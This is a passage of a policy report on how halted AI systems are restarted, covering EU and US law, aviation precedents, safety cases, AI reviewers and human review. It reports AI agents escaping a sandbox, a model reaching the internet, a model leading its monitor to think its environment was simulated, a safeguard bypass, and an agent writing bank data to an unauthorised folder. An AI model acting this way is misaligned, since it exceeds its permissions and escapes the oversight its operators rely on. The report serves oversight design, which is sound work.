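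The argument for this exception is about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's model prevents little harm and may drive customers to the less careful company. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies also contained an escape clause, but a company that used it would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and that it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger.

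Critics reply that OpenAI would judge whether it had met its own conditions. There is also a risk that safeguards gradually weaken across the industry. If one company drops its safeguards, a second can lower its own and still be slightly more careful than the first. A third can then point to both when it does the same.

The marginal-risk argument doesn't work for many restarts. A rival's release may make it less useful to keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape from a sandbox, or less harmful to a hospital whose network they break into. The exception might justify restarting a public service that OpenAI had halted over misuse, but it gives hardly any reason to restart agents that had acted on their own.

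### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design the system so that people can oversee it and can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act does not define a safe state, and it has no equivalent of the European rule that releasing a factory machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine.

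A railway disaster shows why the definition matters. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. As Perez points out, a halted AI agent can likewise leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which stopping the model doesn't cancel.

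If a provider has reason to think that a high-risk system it has put on the market breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. This implies that a disabled system should comply with the Act before it is restarted. The provider is the first to assess whether the system complies, but a national authority can intervene if the provider fails to act.

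A company that uses the system has a separate duty under Article 26 to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. Suppose a bank suspends a credit-scoring system that has started rejecting applicants for no apparent reason, and a week later the provider sends a corrected version. The Act does not specify whether the bank can start using it immediately, has to test it first or should wait for the authority's opinion.

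Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. For the most urgent categories, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A similar rule might have helped at the Salem nuclear plant, where somebody lubricated most of the failed parts before investigators could test them. But once the provider has told the authorities, the article does not require it to get their approval for a restart.

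Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that nearly all of the Act's reporting triggers apply only after harm has occurred. A provider could discover that its system had narrowly avoided a disaster, then repair and restart it without having to report anything.

The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, Articles 14 and 20 will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They will not cover a paused training run, because they concern systems that a provider supplies for use.

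The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more relevant to the restarts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. For a halted model, this amounts to a restart condition. But signing the Code is voluntary, and each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

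The European Commission can separately order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is no set procedure for ending a withdrawal order.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Neither law lets the recipient of a report halt the model, and neither requires developers to meet any condition before restarting it. Perez's survey does not cover Illinois's SB 315, so it doesn't show whether that text includes such provisions.

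Under the reporting rules, a state may not even learn that a restart decision is under way. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. They identify one trigger that requires no confirmed harm, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion applied.

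California's SB 53 may indirectly affect restarts. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. If OpenAI added a specific restart criterion to that document, ignoring it could violate the law. A company that breaks such a commitment therefore risks more than embarrassment, which gives it a reason to keep the commitment vague.

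### Lifting a stop

The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026, though it had no law written for the purpose. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government based the order on a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

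Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the method. The government validated the repair, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez regards this as the kind of structured return that AI laws almost entirely neglect. The process looked like official approval based on a fixed criterion, but the government never published its order, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criterion existed at the start. It is easy to test whether one known method is blocked, but passing that test does not show that users won't find another. If Anthropic was right about the original danger, the 19-day delay may have been needless.

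Laws and bills elsewhere also pay much more attention to the stop than to its end, as these examples from Perez's research show.

| Text | What triggers the stop | Who orders or makes it | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | Developer, provider or user, at a government agency's request | None stated |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Serious incident | Developer, provider or authority | None stated, but the authority can require a reassessment |
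| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Regulators | None stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress | Incident defined in the bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated |
| PAUSE Act, a California bill that failed | A chatbot user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours | Chatbot's operator | Review by a human moderator |

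Of these, only the failed California bill clearly required a human decision. The chatbot would not have replied until a moderator had read the user's message in context and decided what to do. One person can read a conversation, so the task is manageable. But the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider an order and would get an answer within five days. It could then go to court. These reviews would protect a company against an unjustified order, but they would be less useful to one that accepted the order, repaired its system and wanted to know what it had to prove before restarting it.

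Courts can lift a suspension without finding that the activity is safe. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A judge blocked it because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, since the judge had blocked only the first order. An AI company could raise a similar objection if a government halted all the company's models after one caused an incident.

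Perez considers aviation a better example. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and allowed each aircraft to fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. The agency set no date for the fleet's return and did not wait for the accident investigation to finish. The nuclear rule, by contrast, requires staff to understand the cause before a restart. The FAA's approach could suit AI, where the cause of a model's behaviour may stay unknown for a long time, but only if the repair removes the danger whatever the cause is.

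Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop an AI agent should list the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. Each order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. The expiry date protects companies from a halt that officials have forgotten or can't justify. But if officials needed three weeks to test a repair and the order lasted two, they would have to show that the danger persisted before they had finished testing. An FAA grounding has no such deadline, so an aircraft stays grounded until somebody shows that it is fit to fly.

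## How can fixed checks and human judgement be combined?

Most AI laws and company policies don't specify who approves a restart or on what evidence. An operator can let automated checks block a restart but require a person to authorise it. At the wholesaler, for example, the manager could refuse a restart but not override a failed check. An unsafe restart then happens only if both the checks and the reviewer miss the problem, but needless delays become more common.

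### Six steps in order

The order of the steps matters because a repair can destroy evidence, and a reviewer who arrives too late can only approve what others have already done. One example is the wholesaler's invoice agent, which copied bank details into a shared folder when its export tool failed.

Deleting the copied file might also delete the record of who opened it. To preserve the evidence, the wholesaler should close the folder to everyone, then save the file, its access record, the agent's transcript and the exact version of the model and its instructions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that neither people nor the agents can alter them later.

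The restart decision should state the cause and what remains unknown. The wholesaler knows that the tool failed and the agent looked for another way to deliver its file. It doesn't know why the agent treated the shared folder as acceptable. Each unknown needs a protection that works even if the answer turns out to be bad. Until someone can explain why the agent chose the shared folder, the agent should have no write access to it.

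The operator should also find out where the model's outputs have been used, because repairing only the model that misbehaved may leave its influence in other models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models.

Staff should set the criteria for the checks before they see any results. A failed check blocks the restart even if everyone thinks the check is wrong, for instance because one of the ten trial invoices is out of date. The wholesaler can replace the invoice and repeat the trial, but someone other than the person requesting the restart should approve the change, and the record should show both results.

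**The reviewer should have no stake in restarting the agent.** The finance systems manager knows who uses the folder, but her invoices are piling up, which gives her a reason to want the agent running again. An internal auditor whose work doesn't depend on the agent would be a better reviewer, provided that the manager tells him what she knows.

One option is to approve a limited stage, in which the agent might read invoices but export nothing for a while. The stage has to last long enough for a remaining fault to appear. If an unrepaired agent misbehaves at random, on average once every 24 hours, the probability that it runs for t hours without an incident is e^(−t/24), which is 72% for eight hours, 37% for a day and 5% for three days. The stage must also include whatever caused the original incident, so engineers should switch off the export tool at some point and see what the agent does.

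OpenAI has also used stages, such as the smaller-scale training before its largest RL run in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own alignment as the model gains access. A clean record at one stage may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave at the next, since a model without an internet connection can't show how it would behave with one.

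**The triggers for another halt should be set in advance.** "Halt if the agent writes anything outside the accounts system" is a usable trigger, whereas "halt if it behaves worryingly" leaves people to argue later about what counts as worrying. Triggers can work automatically. IT之家 reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run would be paused if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This is particularly important in a limited stage, where the limits should stop most attempts from succeeding, so a trigger based on actual harm might never fire.

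### When is a review worth its cost?

Once the checks pass, the operator could restart the system immediately or pay for a review. The review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > R + f × (1 − p) × D

Here p is the chance that a serious fault remains after the checks, d is the share of such faults that the review catches, and L is the loss if a faulty system restarts. R is the cost of the review, including the time the system waits for it. The reviewer wrongly holds back a share f of safe restarts, and each such delay costs D.

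Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 2%, d is 30%, R is $0.2 million, f is 10% and D is $2 million. The expected cost is $0.396 million (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.98 × 2).

| Loss from an unsafe restart | Expected benefit of review | Expected cost of review | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.6 million | $0.396 million | Yes |
| $20 million | $0.12 million | $0.396 million | No |

The break-even loss is $66 million. For a paused coding task with a possible loss of $1,000, the same p and d give a benefit of $6, which would pay for a few minutes of a person's time.

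The most important number may be d, which depends on what evidence the reviewer sees. Suppose 1,000 restarts passed every check, but 20 of them still have a serious fault. In 4 of the 20, the checks misread a trace of the fault in the evidence they used. In the other 16, the fault left no trace in that evidence. A reviewer who sees only the same evidence can find only the 4. If she spots half of them, she catches 2 of the 20, so d is 10%. Even with $100 million at stake, her review is then worth only $0.2 million, about half its cost.

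If engineers improve the checks until they catch those 4 faults as well, her d falls to zero and her review only holds back safe restarts. If instead she can also read the agents' messages and talk to the people who investigated, she may catch 4 of the other 16. Together with the original 2, that brings d to the 30% in the table. Reviewing evidence the checks don't cover is therefore much more useful than reviewing the same dashboard again.

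Nobody knows p or L precisely for a major AI restart, so the formula can't settle such a decision. It is more useful for working out how effective a review must be to justify its cost. With $100 million at stake, the hypothetical review pays for itself only if it catches at least a fifth of the remaining faults, and the operator can judge whether that is plausible.

### Five properties that limit automation

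The full procedure would be absurd for every crashed job. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five properties for deciding how far to automate an action in software security:

- consequence, the severity of the harm if the action is wrong
- reversibility, whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- time pressure, whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it
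- verifiability, whether an independent check exists for the thing that matters
- adversarial exposure, whether an attacker could shape the information behind the action, or whether the action affects the models and checks themselves

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because an error does limited damage if it can be undone. Full automation is appropriate only if the action is harmless and quickly reversible, there is a good independent check, and exposure to attack is low. If the action could do serious harm or can't be undone, and there is time for review, a person should approve it. If such an action also lacks a good check, the machine should only provide information to the person who decides.

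The properties give quite different answers for three kinds of restart.

| Property | Crashed training job | Paused agent task | Model withdrawn after unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low, mostly wasted computing | Depends on what the agent can reach | High |
| Reversibility | High, with checkpoints | High in a sealed workspace, low for emails and payments | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Low | Low, though delay is expensive |
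| Verifiability | High, with a hardware test | Partial, since the user knows what she meant | Low |
| Adversarial exposure | Low if data and settings are unchanged | High if the agent reads outside text | High |
| Who restarts it | A program | The user, or a program in a sealed workspace | A named senior person, after all six steps |

Ghanem treats time pressure as a main reason to automate, but a halted system can usually wait. The number of crashed jobs is the better reason to automate restarting them, and Ghanem accepts that reason too.

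The answer for the crashed job is uncertain because Ghanem counts any action that touches a model's weights as exposed, and a resumed training job changes them. On that strict reading, a program could still restart the job, but only within limits that a person had set, such as a lockout after three restarts, and with someone able to stop it and check a sample afterwards.

The ratings don't affect the outcome for the withdrawn model. Ghanem always reserves some decisions for people, including signing off an incident, retraining a model and accepting the remaining risk, because current rules make a person or organisation answer for an AI system's risks. He accepts that a country could choose otherwise. His argument is about responsibility and doesn't show that the person will decide well.

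The framework is conceptual, and Ghanem reports no experiment. He lets each organisation decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two companies could treat the same paused task differently. The five properties determine only whether a program is allowed to restart a task, and whether it should do so depends on the restart gain as well.

### Making the case for a restart

A major restart involves too much evidence for a list of passed checks to be convincing. A safety case is meant to connect that evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim.

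OpenAI's restart of 7 July shows why the argument linking evidence to a claim matters. The claim could have been that the cyber evaluations were safe to resume, and the evidence could have been that the rebuilt server had refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. To link them, someone would have had to write that the agents would not find another way out. The refused requests did not support that statement, and a reviewer could have seen this without knowing anything about servers.

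*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers write safety cases for their own high-stakes decisions as well as for regulators, partly because writing out an argument is a good way to test it. A safety case covers a single system, so it can address what a particular model did and how staff repaired it. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which apply to all of each company's models, barely address either.

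#### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, while its frontier training was paused. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", a requirement that would cover restarts. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

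Some of the guidelines resemble fixed checks. According to The Indian Express, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set specific thresholds for blocking, remove opportunities for reward hacking from the training data, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning.

Several senior managers would also review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家 lists the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This is close to the design described above, since threshold checks can stop a run and each manager can refuse a run that passes those checks.

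The research lead has an obvious stake in the run, though. OpenAI would make the managers responsible for the safety case and incident response, and count both in their performance appraisals. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but perhaps also a reason to play down incidents. Giving a veto to someone with a stake does little harm as long as others have one too. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

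The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required safety reviews at each stage. But it said only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, without specifying when it must. OpenAI later proposed shared industry standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The limit would fix when a company has to make its case, but the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this requirement.

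#### Safety on paper

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI are usually made only once the model exists, and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers would not accept this, because they consider an aircraft safe based on decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start with development and continue until the system is retired. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision.

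A restart seems especially likely to produce paper safety, because by then the company has spent weeks on repairs and badly wants to resume. To guard against this, the company could start from the safety case it had before the incident and identify the claim that the incident disproved. For OpenAI's July evaluation, this might be the claim that the sandbox would contain the agents whatever they tried. In the new case, the company would then have to explain why the replacement claim is better supported. If the company had no earlier safety case, looking for one would at least show that nobody had written down why the system was safe to run.

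Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, because an argument has to fit its system and change with it. Fixed checks are in tension with this view, though less so if they only set a minimum that the safety case can add to but not weaken.

OpenAI's guidelines came out six months after this criticism and address part of it. They require a safety case during training rather than at release, and they cover early decisions such as the choice of tasks and graders. If a weak case never stops a run, the requirement is only paperwork. The criticism is based on long practice in other industries, not on a measurement of how many accidents safety cases prevent.

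### AI reviewers

An AI model can also review the evidence. It is not deterministic, but it can read far more than a person can. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. When a model reached the internet in September, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

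Letting an AI reviewer call in a person is much safer than letting it approve a restart, because unnecessary calls waste time, whereas a wrong approval lets a faulty system run.

One reason for caution is that AI reviewers may share blind spots with the models they review. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software failures:

chance that a fault occurs and escapes = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance

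The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss faults in the situations where the other model makes them. Suppose a model writes repairs, 10% of which are faulty, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of the faults that people planted as a test. If the two models' errors were independent, 2% of repairs would be faulty and pass review. But if the reviewer misses 60% of the model's own faults, the figure is 6%. That is 3 times the figure expected under independence, a ratio Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio.

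Ghanem cites two preprints from 2026 in which programs written by different AI models failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In one, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five programs brought less than half the improvement expected from independent failures. An AI reviewer from a different company therefore probably helps, but less than a fully independent one would. Ghanem also cites research that found models' errors becoming more alike as the models became more capable, which would weaken AI review as the systems under review became more dangerous. Nobody has yet measured the effect of these shared errors on restart decisions.

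An AI reviewer can also accept claims made by the system it is judging, as Anthropic's offline monitor did when Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated. Its verdicts also vary, so an impatient operator can repeat the review until the system passes. If a reviewer wrongly passes a faulty system 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one pass. The operator should set the number of attempts beforehand and let any failure block the restart.

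AI reviewers have one advantage over people, which is that they are easier to test. An operator can show an AI reviewer a thousand planted faults overnight to measure d, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. A human reviewer would need months to get through that many faults, and would notice that they were being tested.

AI reviewers are probably best used to block restarts and to point a human reviewer to the passages she should read. They could also authorise a restart where the five properties would let any program do so, such as for a coding task in a sealed workspace. If they choose everything she reads, she will miss whatever they overlook, so she should also read some transcripts that she has picked at random.

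### Remedies for weak human review

Automation bias may still lead the human reviewer in this design to approve whatever passes the checks, and a long run of false alarms may lead her to dismiss valid flags, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

#### Seeded faults

A company can plant known faults in the material under review and count how many the reviewer finds. Ghanem recommends this to measure reviewers and to keep them alert. He cites research in which experts lost their vigilance when automation was consistently right, and recovered it when its reliability varied.

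Measuring a reviewer takes many seeded faults. If she finds 6 out of 20, the best estimate of d is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. In the invented example with $100 million at stake, review was worthwhile if d was above 20%, so this test can't show whether her review is worthwhile. If she finds 60 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 24–37%, all of which is above 20%. Seeding is therefore practical for frequent decisions, such as those on flagged training environments, but not for a restart that happens twice a year. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, and staff can't plant a type of fault that nobody has thought of. They must plant the faults in a copy of the evidence, not in the system that is about to restart.

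Ghanem would also have the reviewer record her judgement before she sees the result of the automated checks. This is difficult when the checks come first, because she receives only cases that have passed and so already knows the result. The operator could mix in some unmarked cases that failed a check. This is safe because those systems would stay halted whatever she decided, and the cases would also serve as seeded faults.

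#### Recorded dissent

According to thezvi's list, OpenAI's guidelines include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. This makes objecting part of the job, so nobody has to volunteer for it.

A recorded objection may still change nothing, as when Commissioner Gilinsky objected to the restart at Salem. Objections would have more effect if each dissenter named an event that would prove her right, and the company added it to the triggers for another halt. An engineer who thinks the invoice agent will find another folder to write to could name "any attempt to write to a location not on the list". Such an attempt would then stop the agent without anyone having to reopen the argument.

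People also have to feel free to object. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, argues that the deeper problem is the companies' culture rather than particular rules or laws. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way. Robinson is only one person who left, and those who stayed may see the company differently. But a dissent procedure is no use if staff expect to suffer for using it, and an outsider can't tell from an empty dissent record whether everyone agreed or some people were afraid to object.

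#### Independent approval

Reviewers from outside the company have the least stake in a restart. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have attempted this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

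OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This arrangement is better than having a company publish its own summary of a private report, but thezvi points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

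An outsider may raise d in the formula because she has nothing to gain from a restart, or lower it because she sees less than the staff do, so access matters as much as independence. OpenAI describes the four groups' work as complementing its safety cases, which is different from approving a restart. Assessors who find a serious problem may have to rely on the company to act on it.

#### Checklists that make people talk

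A checklist can get people to tell each other what they know, but it can also become a box-ticking exercise. The evidence from surgery is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams stopped to go through it before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Some items were simple checks, such as whether the patient had received antibiotics. Others required conversation. Team members introduced themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each said aloud what might go wrong.

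The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. The teams also had training and knew researchers were observing them.

Ontario introduced surgical checklists across the province. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could be due to chance.

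| Study | Hospitals | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario result is compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with anything close to a halving. Ontario's patients were also already at lower risk, which left less to improve. Another explanation is that many teams completed the form without having the conversation. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the researchers did not observe how the teams used it. If this explanation is right, a record of completed checklists shows almost nothing about whether they work.

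Anyone can tick a checklist item such as "Logs reviewed: yes", but a particular person has to answer the question "Who here has read the agents' messages, and what surprised you?" In early July, OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the message board from the answer.
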